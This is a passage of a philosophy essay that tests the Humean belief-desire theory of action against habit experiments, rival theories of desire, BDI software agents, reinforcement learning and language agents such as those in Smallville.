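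These results show that habit can weaken the influence of taste, but not that it removes that influence. A 10-point difference that isn't significant might still be real. In the first experiment, the effect of staleness depended on both habit and setting, but this pattern only just reached significance (p = 0.043). People also ate more when they liked the popcorn more, and the researchers found no sign that this link was weaker in people with strong habits.

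The reply that the behaviour isn't intentional is much less plausible here than it was for the rats. Someone who eats popcorn for a quarter of an hour isn't acting by reflex, and they would surely stop if they heard that it was poisoned. A better reply is that people have a background desire. They might want something to nibble during a film, however it tastes. But they should have this desire whichever hand they use, so the Humean has to explain why changing hands mattered. Using the non-dominant hand might have drawn people's attention to what they were eating. On Sinhababu's theory, that would increase the force of their desire not to eat something unpleasant.

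Attention is a less convincing explanation for the difference between the cinema and the meeting room. In a pilot test, people found the music videos as absorbing as the trailers, and participants in the two rooms gave the popcorn similar ratings. The Humean could suggest instead that sitting in a cinema makes regular popcorn-eaters want to nibble. The setting would then cause them to eat by producing a desire. People in the cinema were not significantly hungrier than people in the meeting room, but people can want to nibble without feeling hungry.

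### Trying to create habits in people

A cinema-goer's habit may be years old, and nobody can say exactly what produced it. Researchers would rather create habits in the laboratory, as they do with rats, but this has proved surprisingly difficult in people. In a study by Tricomi and colleagues, published in 2009, 31 people learned to press keys for two snacks, training for either one day or three. They then ate one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. Those trained for three days changed their key-pressing less in response than those trained for one.

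De Wit and colleagues tried five times to show that longer training produces habits, and failed each time. In one experiment, 74 students could avoid a mild electric shock to either wrist by pressing the correct foot pedal when a signal appeared. One group practised twice with each signal and the other 33 times. The researchers then disconnected the shock equipment from one wrist and told the students they had done so. On average, students cut their responses to the signal for that wrist by 74%, and to the signal for the other wrist by only 2%. The extra practice made no significant difference.

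A second experiment used an unpleasant noise in place of shocks, and some of its 72 participants practised 96 times with each signal. They still responded much less once the researchers had removed the earpiece on one side, and those with the most training were no less flexible than those with the least. In a third experiment, 43 people earned points in the form of pictures of coins, some of which became worthless after a pretend stock market crash. Responses practised 160 times were no harder to drop than those practised 32 times. The other two experiments repeated the one by Tricomi and colleagues but did not reproduce its result.

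A Humean would expect these failures, but they don't show that people never act from habit. Pressing a pedal 96 times over two days is very little practice compared with years of making coffee, and de Wit and colleagues acknowledge that more training might have had an effect. Their participants also knew they were taking part in a test, so they had a reason to pay attention.

Two other research teams later repeated Tricomi's experiment with food. They too found that longer training made no difference, but many people in both training groups kept pressing for the snack they had just eaten. Both teams suggested that the task was so good at creating habits that one day was enough. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, propose the simpler explanation that many of these people still wanted the snack. They knew they wouldn't have to eat it immediately,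 and they might have been saving it for later.

To test this, Vázquez-Millán and colleagues replaced the snacks with money. After 107 students had trained for either one day or three, one of the two outcomes began to cost them money. Longer training again failed to make them less sensitive to the change. Seventy-one students clearly adjusted their responses, and 36 adjusted them much less. If practice creates habits, more of the 36 should have come from the three-day group, but fewer did (12 out of 52, compared with 24 out of 55 in the one-day group). The 36 also rated the outcome that cost them money as more pleasant than the other students did, which suggests that some of them had misunderstood the instructions. When the researchers went back to the data from the two food experiments, they found the same kind of link between how much the snack had lost its appeal and how much people changed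 their behaviour.

This is good evidence for the background-desire reply, at least in these experiments. Some people who seemed to be acting from habit were probably pursuing something they still wanted. But the correlation was only moderate (0.32), so this doesn't explain everyone who kept pressing.

Beliefs can be overlooked in the same way. *Kicking the habit* (2018) re-examines a test that researchers had used as evidence of habit, and finds that people knew enough about the outcomes of their responses for this knowledge to have guided those responses. In *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (2025), Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues changed what participants had reason to believe by making pressing prevent the reward, which stayed as valuable as before. A habit should persist despite this change, but the researchers found no sign that it did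 in three experiments with up to three days of training.

The clearest laboratory evidence for human habits comes from tests that give people almost no time to respond. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues report that the habitual responses seen under this time pressure disappear when the same people have longer to prepare. Some researchers infer that people form habits but can usually suppress them. A Humean can accept this and treat the fast response as a slip. On this view, the participant meant to press a key, whichever one was now correct, and pressed the old one unintentionally, much as the professor tried the closed door.

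### Chicks that chased their food away

In the devaluation tests, the animal or person no longer wants the reward. Hershberger (1986), in *An approach through the looking-glass*, left the desire in place and made the usual way of satisfying it fail. Forty hungry chicks, a few days old, learned to eat from a food cup. Hershberger then put each chick in a straight runway, where a machine tracked its movement and moved the cup in the same direction. For half the chicks, the cup moved half as far as they did, so they could reach it by walking further than usual. For the others, the cup moved twice as far as they did.

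Suppose the cup is 10 cm in front of one of these other chicks. If the chick walks 5 cm towards it, the cup moves away by 10 cm, and the gap grows:

10 + 10 − 5 = 15 cm

If the chick walks 10 cm in the opposite direction, the cup follows by 20 cm and catches up with it:

10 + 10 − 20 = 0 cm

To eat, the chick has to walk away from the food. Each chick had ten trials a day for ten days, with a minute per trial to reach the cup. When the cup moved twice as far as the chick, the chicks reached it on only 35% of trials if the cup moved alone, and on 22% if everything they could see moved with it. The chicks whose cup moved half as far succeeded on 99% and 94% of trials, respectively. With the machine switched off, every group succeeded at least 96% of the time, so the chicks had no trouble walking and had not lost their appetite.

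The difficulty for the Humean here is the belief. If a chick ran towards the cup because it believed that this would bring the food closer, it kept that belief through 100 trials of contrary evidence. A Humean might say that the belief is unconscious and inborn, and that ten days in a strange runway were not enough to overturn it. Some human delusions last much longer. But beliefs are supposed to change with the evidence, so the less a state responds to evidence, the less reason there is to call it a belief.

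Hershberger thought that the chick was trying to bring about a certain view, with the cup close in front of it, rather than simply giving a fixed response to the cup. On his account, the chick moves automatically to reduce any difference between that view and what it sees. Walking forwards normally reduces the difference, but the machine reversed this, so each correction made the difference larger. If Hershberger is right, the chick has an end but no belief about how to reach it. Its running would then be a counterexample to the necessity claim, provided that it was intentional, but the completeness claim could survive. Sinhababu's version of the model covers only human beings, so the chicks can't be a counterexample to it.

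### Where action begins

A Humean can set aside nearly all these cases by denying that they are intentional actions. Gendler notes that someone defending a theory that ties belief to behaviour can always make the two match, "so long as one is free to make relevant alterations from both directions". The theorist can adjust either what the person believes or what counts as behaviour. The Humean therefore needs an independent test of whether the behaviour was intentional, as in the case of the man who visits his friend in hospital out of routine.

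One possible test is whether people treat what they did as a mistake. The professor turns away from the closed door towards an open one. The person who went to the bathroom for scissors is surprised to find a toothbrush in their mouth. Neither would say they meant to do what they did, and this judgment doesn't depend on any theory about beliefs and desires. If the Humean sets these slips aside for this reason, the model could still turn out to be false.

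The same test counts against setting aside the popcorn or the coffee, because people who eat popcorn at the cinema don't regard it as a mistake. When Neal and colleagues asked 22 people why they ate it there, 17 said, more or less, that it tasted good. Carruthers would reply that people invent such reasons afterwards, and the cinema-goers who ate stale popcorn are some evidence for this. But if people's explanations of their own behaviour are this unreliable, he can't assume that the coffee-maker wasn't acting intentionally.

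Outcome devaluation can't be the test of whether a behavior counts as an action. If behavior that continues after the outcome is devalued isn't action, neither the overtrained rats nor anyone else can be a counterexample, and the belief-desire model is true by definition.

A weaker requirement is that the person could have stopped. Suppose the person making coffee puts the grinder down when their partner calls out that there is no milk. Even if the sight of the kitchen started the habit, the person's beliefs and desires were able to interrupt it. By ordinary standards, that seems to be enough control for grinding the beans to count as something they did on purpose. But if their beliefs and desires merely allowed the habit to run, something else caused their hands to move.

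Whether this refutes the completeness claim depends on whether that something else is a mental state. If the habit is only a link in the nervous system between seeing the kitchen and reaching for the grinder, the Humean can treat it as a nonmental cause, like random noise. Neal and colleagues, however, hold that a familiar setting brings the usual response to mind, and that people then act on it. The thought of reaching for the grinder is mental, but it isn't a belief, because it doesn't represent how things are. It would be a desire only if it disposed the person to find another way to grind the beans when the grinder was missing. Without that disposition, it would be a third kind of mental cause.

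The best counterexample would be someone who carried out a habit while paying attention, could have stopped, did not want the result and did not think afterwards that they had made a mistake. The cinema-goers with stale popcorn come closest, since they ate food they disliked and could have put the box down. But people can dislike what they are eating and still want to eat it. Neal and colleagues asked how hungry people were and how much they liked the popcorn, but not whether they wanted to keep eating.

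## What a state must be like to count as a desire

Someone who keeps eating stale popcorn without enjoying it may or may not want it, depending on what wanting involves. If any state that moves a person to eat counts as a desire, they want the popcorn. If a desire must also involve, say, pleasure at the thought of the next mouthful, perhaps they don't.

Critics use this ambiguity to object to the Humean claim that beliefs and desires account for every mental cause of action. If a desire is any mental state that can cause action together with a belief about means, the claim is safe from counterexamples, but only because Humeans call every such state a desire. If a desire must also have other features, the claim is informative but could be false, because a judgment or an intention might move people without having those features. Sinhababu attributes versions of this objection to G. F. Schueler,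 Darwall, Scanlon and McDowell, who suspect that Humeans defend the claim in the first sense and then think they have established it in the second.

PhilPapers' *desire and motivation* notes that philosophers often use "desire" as a technical term for any motivational state. In *The Nature of Desire*, Lauria and Deonna (2017) call the view that desire is essentially motivation the main dogma on the subject, and say that its supporters rarely defend it in detail. They suggest that someone who confesses a desire to see Juliet is saying more than that they are inclined to go and see her.

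### A disposition to act

On Smith's account, to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes is likely to bring it about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses an example to show why the account mentions belief. A woman with a stutter is disposed to stutter, but it would be absurd to conclude that she wants to. On Smith's account, she would want to only if she were also disposed to do other things she believed would make her stutter.

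Even Smith's thin notion of desire excludes some states. If an overtrained rat presses a lever for food it no longer wants, and would do nothing else to get that food, the state that causes the pressing is not a desire for food. But the notion still covers many states, including the student's unfelt plan to study for a test. An evaluative belief would also qualify if it disposed someone to do whatever would bring about the outcome they believed to be good, unless the Humean had a separate argument that no belief can do this.

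Some critics think the account covers too much. Dennis Stampe describes a tennis player who believes that serving in a certain way will make him double-fault, and who is so nervous that this belief disposes him to serve that way. The account would count his belief as a desire to double-fault, though he doesn't want to. Ruth Millikan and David Papineau define a desire as a state whose *function* is to produce action, which excludes the player's belief because causing double faults is not its function. However, someone who thinks that evaluative beliefs can move people may say that moving people is part of those beliefs' function.

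In an example from Warren Quinn, which Pober (2025) discusses in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, a man called Radioman turns on every radio he comes across. He gets no pleasure from it and can't say why he does it. On Smith's account he wants the radios to be on, but many people find it odd to call this a desire.

### Pleasure and attention

In *What desire is*, Sinhababu (2005) proposed two conditions for desire. A person who desires something will do what they believe can bring it about, and the desire must also be linked in some way to their pleasure or displeasure. For example, they might be pleased when the outcome becomes more likely. Radioman meets only the first condition, so his state does not count as a desire.

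In 2009 Sinhababu weakened that condition to allow for desires that are outweighed by stronger ones, and added that desire affects attention. He also distinguished two kinds of desire by the feelings they bring. An aversion brings anxiety or relief, as it did for the man who had promised to visit his friend. A positive desire, such as the desire for a good meal, brings delight or disappointment.

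Vivid images strengthen desires of both kinds. Sinhababu illustrates this with a story from Hume, in which Themistocles had a secret plan to make Athens supreme at sea by burning the other Greeks' ships. The Athenians let only Aristides hear it, and he reported that it would be very advantageous but terribly unjust. They voted unanimously against it. Hume denied that this showed a great passion for justice, because the voters had heard only the word "advantage" and could not picture what they were giving up. Sinhababu adds that they might well have voted the other way if they had imagined the burning ships and the undefended coasts.

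These effects let Sinhababu answer the objection that his theory is empty. The theory predicts what people will feel and notice as well as what they will do, and he accepts that if people lacked these experiences, there would be reason to reject it. But including these effects in the account of desire also makes exceptions easier to find. If the student sits down to study without feeling anything about it, the state that moved her may not be a desire in his sense.

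Sinhababu could say that her desire is calm, and that its other effects are too faint to notice. *Holistic* theories also allow for calm desires, because they require a desire to have enough of the usual features but no particular one, though "enough" is vague. A Humean who accepted a desire with none of these features except motivation would be returning to the thin reading.

### Learning from reward

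Timothy Schroeder, who later developed his theory with Nomy Arpaly, defines desire by the brain mechanism that he thinks produces its familiar effects. On their theory, a person desires something if getting it counts as a reward, in the technical sense that it triggers a certain kind of learning. The brain's reward system compares the reward it receives with the reward it predicted:

learning signal = reward received − reward expected

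A positive signal raises the value the system records for the thing received and makes the behaviour that led to it more likely. A negative signal does the opposite. Desires can persist while a person is asleep, so Schroeder identifies them with the way the system is organised, not with the signals themselves.

Pober gives the example of Homer, who loved Milky Way bars as a child. As an adult he buys one, and his mouth waters as he unwraps it, but it tastes far too sweet. If he expected a reward of, say, 8 and received 1, the learning signal is the difference, −7. On Arpaly and Schroeder's theory, Homer didn't want the Milky Way, because getting it wasn't rewarding. They can say that he wanted a certain taste and wrongly believed the bar would provide it. Pober thinks it more natural to say that Homer wanted the bar until he tasted it, and so identifies desires with states that predict reward.

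Both versions exclude Radioman, since turning on a radio gives him no reward and nothing suggests that he expects one. Oddly, they also imply that a creature unable to move or feel could have desires, provided it could learn in the right way. Schroeder accepts this because he thinks that desires produce action and feeling only contingently. His theory therefore does not make the completeness claim empty. If an intention caused someone to go to the library without depending on the reward system, it would be an exception to the claim, even if it were outwardly indistinguishable from a desire.

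### Representing value

In *Pleasure and Desire*, Carruthers holds that desires represent the value of things. When people consider an option, they imagine it, and the brain responds with some degree of pleasure or displeasure. That response becomes part of how they represent the option. Carruthers thinks pleasure carries information about what is good for the organism, so a desire can be correct or incorrect, as a belief can. Someone who looks forward to a fifth drink may be representing it as better than it is.

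Many philosophers instead explain pleasure in terms of desire, saying that a pleasant experience is one that a person wants to have or to continue. Carruthers objects that people enjoy finishing a tedious job, but rarely want the finishing to continue or want another such job to finish.

If desires represent value, they do not have the direction of fit that philosophers usually give them. Carruthers holds that only the intentions that result from decisions call for the world to change, except that a desire also includes an automatic urge to act, which does so too. This urge leads to action unless something inhibits it. But he thinks that decisions depend mainly on the pleasure, and that the urge affects them only indirectly, because holding it back can be unpleasant.

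On Carruthers's view, every action that follows from a decision is an exception to the completeness claim, because an intention directly causes the action. A Humean can reply that these intentions, like the student's plan to study, are desires in Smith's broad sense. But the dispute is about more than labels, because if Carruthers is right that the ordinary notion of desire treats two kinds of state as one, a decision could keep guiding someone after the option stopped seeming pleasant.

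### Wanting without liking

Research by the neuroscientist Kent Berridge suggests a different division. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (Berridge, 2018) distinguishes the pull of a reward, or of a cue for it, from the pleasure of the reward itself. The pull depends on dopamine-related systems in the brain. Berridge calls the pull "wanting" and the pleasure "liking", using quotation marks because both can occur without conscious feeling. He also separates cue-triggered wanting from considered wanting, the ordinary kind that rests on what a person thinks would be good. A smoker who has decided to quit may feel the pull of a cigarette packet on a table while wanting, on reflection, to leave it alone.

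Wanting and liking usually go together, but researchers can alter one without the other. According to *Liking versus Wanting*, an unpublished draft that overlaps with earlier work by Richard Holton and Berridge, stimulating one part of an animal's brain makes it eat more and work harder for food without showing more pleasure. Stimulating another part makes it smack its lips more over its food but not eat more. According to the theory in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, drugs can make some people's dopamine systems lastingly more sensitive, so that they want drugs more even if they don't enjoy them more.

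Berridge also describes an experiment in which people saw happy, neutral or angry faces too briefly to notice them. Their reported moods didn't change. But thirsty people who had seen happy faces poured and drank more of a fruit drink than those who had seen neutral faces, and were willing to pay more for it. Angry faces had the opposite effect. The faces affected only people who were already thirsty, so they seem to have altered an existing motivation.

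Rolls's theory, described in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, does not sharply separate wanting from liking. On this theory, a single specification of something as a reward explains both why an animal works for it and how the animal feels on getting it. This would be an efficient arrangement for evolution to produce. But even if wanting and liking have a common origin, one could later occur without the other, as seems to happen when researchers stimulate the brain directly.

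### The salt lever

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, tested whether an animal could suddenly want something it had only ever found unpleasant. They fitted 12 rats with tubes that delivered liquid into the mouth. One metal lever slid out of the wall with a sound before the rats received a 9% salt solution, which is about three times as salty as seawater. A second lever came before sugar water, and a third came before no liquid at all. The rats didn't have to press the levers to receive the liquid. After at least 50 pairings, they were turning away from the salt lever, and sometimes pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

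The researchers then gave the rats injections that produced a strong appetite for salt, a state that was new to them. The next day the salt lever appeared again, without salt water. The rats approached, sniffed and nibbled it the first time it appeared. They pressed it over 1,000% more than on any earlier day. They were no keener on the sugar lever than before and still ignored the third lever, so the injections hadn't made them more interested in levers in general. Once their sodium levels had recovered, they were much less attracted to the salt lever.

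Past pleasure can't explain the change, because the rats had never tasted this solution as anything but disgusting. Robinson and Berridge explain it with a formula from an earlier model, which adds the effect of the animal's present state to the value it has learned. Leaving out any later rewards, the formula is:

pull of the cue = learned value + log *κ*

Here *κ* (kappa) reflects the present state of the brain and body. If that state is the same as during training, *κ* is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the learned value is unchanged. Suppose the salt lever has a learned value of −2. If the new appetite raises *κ* to 150, whose natural logarithm is about 5, the pull becomes −2 + 5 = 3, and the rat approaches without having learned anything new about the lever. Berridge (2023) concludes that an animal can desire even an outcome that it remembers as bad and predicts will be bad.

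The experiment separates wanting from remembered pleasure but not from present pleasure. Over 80% of the rats responded to the salt lever with the tongue movements and paw-licking that pleasant tastes normally produce. When they received salt water later that day, they showed 40 times as many of these reactions to it as on any earlier day.

It is also unclear whether the rats were pursuing salt. Pressing the lever had never produced any, and Robinson and Berridge note that in earlier experiments, rats with a new appetite for salt chose actions that would get them some only after tasting it in their new state. The lever attracted the rats, but perhaps not because they believed that approaching it would bring them something they wanted.

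### Which account covers which cases

On Smith's account, the attraction was a desire for salt only if it disposed the rats to do whatever they believed would get them salt, and their earlier failures are evidence against this. The rats might instead have desired to be near the lever itself, which researchers could test by blocking the way and seeing whether the rats found another route. Sinhababu can point to the rats' attention and signs of pleasure as evidence of desire, but his account also requires desires to combine with beliefs about means.

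On Schroeder's account, the rats plausibly wanted salt before they tasted it, because their bodies had changed so that salt would now be rewarding. Pober's account has more difficulty, because if expected reward depends only on past experience, the rats expected something nasty and so didn't want the salt. To say that they did want it, Pober would have to allow a new bodily state to change the expectation immediately. Carruthers can count the attraction as a desire, since it seems to have involved both pleasure and an urge.

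Addiction is a better test because addicts plan. *Liking versus Wanting* describes an addict who sees nothing good about taking a drug but still goes to great lengths to get it. An addict who usually injects a drug may snort it if that is the only way to take it, so this is not just a habit. The table compares this addict with the student who carries out a plan to study without feeling anything about it.

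| Account | The addict's craving | The student's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Smith | A desire | A desire |
| Sinhababu | A desire, if being unable to get the drug distresses the addict | Not a desire, unless it has some effect on feeling |
| Arpaly and Schroeder | Not a desire, so far as it comes from overestimating the reward | A desire only if carrying it out would be rewarding |
| Pober | A desire | A desire only if the reward system predicts a reward |
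| Carruthers | A goal or an urge | An intention |

Any state marked "not a desire" in the table is a possible exception to the completeness claim. Arpaly and Schroeder hold that addicts' reward systems keep predicting more reward than the drug delivers, and that this prediction helps to drive their behaviour. They conclude that addicts may be less responsible for what they do, because their behaviour doesn't come from their desires. A Humean who accepted this theory could try to classify the prediction as a belief, since it represents how rewarding the drug will be. But the prediction persists through repeated disappointment, whereas beliefs are supposed to change in response to evidence.

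Humeans can avoid such exceptions by adopting Smith's account, on which both the addict and the student have desires. They must then show that their claim still rules out something that could happen. It does if an emotion could move people to act regardless of what they believed the action would achieve.

### Telling a stronger desire from a direct push

The earlier example of the café and the dog shows how one might find out. The desire for coffee favours going with a force of 8, and the desire not to be bitten opposes it with a force of 6. If the person becomes afraid, the fear might raise the force of the desire not to be bitten from 6 to 20, or it might leave that desire unchanged and add a fixed push of 7 against going. These numbers are only illustrative, since nobody has measured such forces.

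If the person thinks there is a 0.5 risk of a bite, the force against going is the same in both cases:

stronger desire: 20 × 0.5 = 10

direct push: (6 × 0.5) + 7 = 10

Either way, 10 is more than 8, and the person stays at home. Then a neighbour persuades them that the risk is only 0.25:

stronger desire: 20 × 0.25 = 5

direct push: (6 × 0.25) + 7 = 8.5

With the stronger desire, the person now goes for coffee, but with the direct push they still stay at home. The results differ because a stronger desire multiplies the effect of the believed risk, while a push adds the same amount at any level of risk. With these numbers, the predictions differ whenever the believed risk is between about 0.17 and 0.4.

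A researcher wouldn't need to know the strengths beforehand. They could vary the risk and find the smallest reward that would get someone to walk past the dog. If fear only strengthened the desire not to be bitten, its effect on this reward should disappear as the believed risk approached zero. If fear also motivated people separately from that desire, they would still need some extra reward to walk past a dog they were certain was harmless.

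Fear may also change how likely a bite seems. Suppose the neighbour says the risk is 0.25, but the frightened person can't bring their own estimate below 0.45. With the stronger desire, the force against going is then 20 × 0.45 = 9, and they stay at home. An observer who assumed that the person believed the neighbour would think fear had directly pushed them to stay. The researcher therefore has to measure what people believe after the reassurance, perhaps by asking them to bet on whether the dog will bite. If fear has raised their estimate, it is affecting their action through a belief, which is consistent with the completeness claim.

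The theories of desire also differ on what the multiplying pattern would show. On Smith's account, if the desire not to be bitten has more influence on action, it is stronger. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a parent may be readier to help a child when wide awake than when sleepy, without caring more about the child. On a theory like Schroeder's, fear might similarly increase the effect of a desire without strengthening the desire itself. Fear would then be a further influence on what the person did, even though it worked through a desire.

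The opposite pattern is ambiguous too, because fear might create a second desire, like the desire for distance in Yip's *Emotions as Modulators of Desire*. Suppose fear gives the coffee drinker a desire of strength 7 to keep away from the dog, and they are certain that walking to the café would bring them near it. The force from this desire is 7 × 1 = 7 whatever the risk of a bite, just like the fixed push.

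To tell these apart, the researcher could offer a route to the café that stays well away from the dog. If the reluctance came from a desire for distance, it should disappear once the person believed the new route would keep them far enough away, but if it came from a push against going to the café, it should remain. A reluctance that no belief about the walk's results could alter would not be a desire even on Smith's account. If fear could produce such a reluctance directly, and the person stayed at home on purpose because of it, the completeness claim would be false.

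## Artificial agents designed with or without beliefs and desires

Sinhababu takes it to be a law of human psychology, but not of all possible creatures, that intentions are made of desires and beliefs. He accepts that programmers could build minds that don't fit this account, writing that "we can make artificial intelligences whose intentions aren't composed of beliefs and desires". He does think that any possible creature with a suitably placed desire and belief has an intention. A robot could therefore intend things even if its designers had given it no separate store of intentions.

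This concession limits what artificial agents can show about people. A program whose intentions are separate from its beliefs and desires shows that such intentions are possible, but not that people have them. Similarly, Bratman suspects that the best account of when to stick to an intention may differ between "reflective, planning agents like us" and an artificial planner.

Researchers can still use programs to check arguments about people. It is very hard to change what a person intends while keeping their beliefs and desires fixed, but this can be easy in a program.

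### Software with a separate store of intentions

Bratman helped turn his theory of plans into a design for software. *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) describes an agent with separate stores of beliefs, desires and intentions. Thinking takes time, so if a robot recalculated its best action at every moment, the world might change before it finished. The design addresses this by using the plans the agent has already adopted to reduce the number of options it has to consider.

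When a new option comes up, a *compatibility filter* checks it against the agent's existing plans. If the option fits, the agent weighs it against any others. If it conflicts with a plan, the agent ignores it, unless an *override mechanism* flags it as important enough to justify reconsidering the plan.

The paper's example is an imaginary repair robot called Rosie, which goes to fix a computer terminal with a faulty display and brings a new picture tube. In one version, Rosie discovers that the contrast is turned off. Turning it up is so much cheaper than replacing the tube that the discovery triggers the override, and Rosie changes its plan. In another version, Rosie finds a spare tube that is slightly better than the one it brought. This does not trigger the override, so Rosie fits the tube it brought, although, given its beliefs and desires, it would have preferred the spare if it had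 weighed the two.

Bratman and colleagues don't regard this as a fault if comparing the tubes would have kept Rosie from more important work. They also argue that no override can be right every time. With a sensitive override, an agent wastes time on comparisons that change nothing, and with an insensitive one it skips some that would have been worth making.

Rao and Georgeff (1995), in *BDI Agents*, describe a working system for managing air traffic, which was then on trial at Sydney airport. ("BDI" stands for belief, desire and intention.) It ran up to 70 or 80 agents at once, and one of them, the sequencer, chose the order in which planes would land. The general design repeats the following cycle:

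1. Read the queue of new events and list the options.
2. Select some of them.
3. Add these to the store of intentions.
4. Carry out any action that an intention calls for now.
5. Add new outside events to the queue.
6. Drop desires and intentions that the agent has fulfilled or can no longer fulfil.

Suppose the queue contains news of several approaching planes. The sequencer lists possible landing orders and selects the best one, given its beliefs about the wind and its desire for efficient landings. It stores this order as an intention, along with an arrival time for each plane. If the wind then changes, an agent following decision theory would recalculate the best order, but the sequencer keeps its schedule until it believes that all the planes have landed or that the next one can't meet its assigned time.

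In a hypothetical case, two copies of the sequencer have the same beliefs about the wind and the same desire to minimise delay. One made its schedule before the wind changed, and that schedule will now cause 9 minutes of delay. The other has just started up and has no schedule, so it calculates one and finds an order that will cause 8 minutes. The copies land the planes in different orders because one of them has a stored intention.

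A Humean could object that the two copies' beliefs now differ, since only the new copy has worked out that the 8-minute order is better. The stored intention would then be an earlier cause that affected the landing order by preventing the older copy from forming that belief. But a programmer could add the belief to the older copy, and under the sequencer's rule that copy would still keep its schedule as long as the planes could meet their times.

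The schedule is a desire in Michael Smith's broad sense, because it sets an end and disposes the system to bring it about. It fits Sinhababu's account of intention less well. He suggests that a desire for a means gets all its force from the desire for the end. Here the desire to minimise delay favours the 8-minute order, yet the schedule still controls the landings. If a person acted this way, Sinhababu could suggest a further desire to avoid rethinking. The sequencer works without such a desire, because its designers built the cycle to limit recalculation.

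However, labelling a data structure "desires" doesn't make it a desire, and researchers describe intentions differently. *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI Architecture* (Rao and Georgeff, 1991) gives intention equal status with belief. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (Agiollo and Omicini, 2025) describes intentions as desires that the agent has adopted for active pursuit, which must be consistent with one another. The second description is much closer to Sinhababu's view, although both may apply to the same software.

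According to Agiollo and Omicini, most agents built with explicit beliefs, desires and intentions still choose among plans that programmers wrote in advance. Dozens of new designs each year add machine learning to some part of the agent, but many developers now leave out these explicit states and rely on a language model to do the reasoning. Others try to combine explicit mental states with language models. *The Belief-Desire-Intention Ontology for modelling mental reality and agency* (Zuppiroli, Longo and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a formal vocabulary for mental states helps language models detect logical inconsistencies.

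These artificial agents show how an intention separate from beliefs and desires could save people from replanning, as Cheng and colleagues suggested, but a habit or a dislike of rethinking could have the same effect.

### Two ways to learn about a lever

Programs can also act without any explicit store of desires or intentions. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. Two such programs might each control a simulated rat that can press a lever for food or pull a chain for water. Food gives a reward of 10 and water a reward of 4.

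One program is a planner, which computer scientists call "model-based". It learns what each action leads to and, separately, what each outcome is worth. To choose between a lever and a chain, it works out that the lever brings food, worth 10, and the chain brings water, worth 4.

The other program is "model-free". It stores only a value for each action, and after each attempt it moves that value part of the way towards the reward it received:

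new value = old value + 0.2 × (reward received − old value)

After long training, its value for the lever is almost exactly 10 and its value for the chain almost exactly 4. Both programs press the lever.

Each simulated rat then eats some of the food away from the lever and receives a reward of 0, as in the devaluation experiments with real rats. The planner changes the value of food to 0. When it returns, it calculates that pressing the lever leads to something worthless, so it pulls the chain and never presses the lever.

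The model-free program hasn't pressed the lever since the food changed, so the lever's value is still 10. It presses and receives 0, and the value begins to fall:

10 → 8 → 6.4 → 5.12 → 4.10 → 3.28

The agent presses the lever five times before the lever's value drops below the chain's. It would do the same if the lever delivered nothing, since worthless food and no food both give a reward of 0.

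The planner stops at once only because it works out its choice afresh. Suppose it had instead stored an intention to collect five pellets. Rao and Georgeff distinguish a "single-minded" agent, which drops an intention only when its beliefs change, from an "open-minded" one, which also drops it when its desires change. A single-minded planner would keep pressing for food it no longer wanted, because it would still believe that the lever delivered pellets. Outcome devaluation alone therefore can't distinguish a habit from an intention that outlasts the desire behind it, but adding a second lever might. If the usual lever jammed, the planner could use another one that it believed delivered pellets, while the model-free program would have no value for the new lever until it had tried it.

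The model-free program's stored value is like a belief in that it estimates how much reward an action will bring and changes when the estimate turns out to be wrong. But the program can't combine this estimate with other information. It can learn that the food is worthless and still not lower the lever's value, because it doesn't represent that the lever leads to food. If beliefs can serve as premises in reasoning, as Archer holds, the stored value is not a belief.

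The stored value also leads to action, as a desire does, but it does not give the program a goal. A desire for food would make the program do other things it believed would bring food, and this program has no such beliefs. Reward is just a number that adjusts the stored values, and the program doesn't look for other ways to increase that number. This counts against a reply a Humean could make, that the program wants reward and believes pressing the lever will bring some. On a theory like Arpaly and Schroeder's, the program may have desired food while food was a reward, but that desire is gone by the time it makes the last five presses.

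The stored value is therefore best classed as neither a belief nor a desire. If it were a mental state and the pressing were intentional, it would be a counterexample to the claim that beliefs and desires account for every mental cause of action. Both conditions are hard to believe of a program that stores two numbers. But if a person's stale-popcorn habit worked in this way, the eating might well be intentional, and the value would be a counterexample if it were also a mental state.

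### Agents that keep their goals in writing

A language agent consists of a language model, which generates text, and a surrounding program that lets the model observe, remember and plan. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *AI Wellbeing* that such agents have beliefs and desires according to most leading theories. Their main example is the agents in Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023.

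Each agent in Smallville starts with a written description of its job, relationships and goals. The surrounding program records what the agent observes. The language model rates how important these memories are, draws general conclusions from them and writes a plan for the day, which the agent can revise as things happen. One agent's description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. It met every other agent, invited them, asked what activities they would like and used their answers.

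Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini compare this behaviour with several theories. On a dispositional theory like Michael Smith's, the agent desired a party because it was disposed to do what it believed would bring one about. On an interpretive theory, an agent has whatever beliefs and desires make good sense of its behaviour, and it is hard to make sense of all those conversations unless the agent wanted a party. Jerry Fodor's theory requires inner states that have content, cause behaviour and work roughly as people ordinarily think beliefs and desires do. The sentences in the agent's files seem to meet these conditions, since they describe the world and affect what the agent does.

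On some theories, language agents may lack desires. If a desire is a disposition to feel pleasure, and language agents feel nothing, they have no desires. They may also lack desires if beliefs and desires are whatever states play the roles that psychologists discover in humans.

Fodor's theory matters most for the completeness claim, which is about causes. Because the goal and the plan are separate pieces of text, a researcher could delete the sentence about wanting a party after the agent had written its plan for the day. If the agent still invited people, the plan might have caused the invitations without the desire, as with the woman who fetches a poster of a band she no longer likes. But the language model could infer the goal from a plan that includes "ask the neighbours what games they want at the party", so deleting the sentence might not remove the desire.

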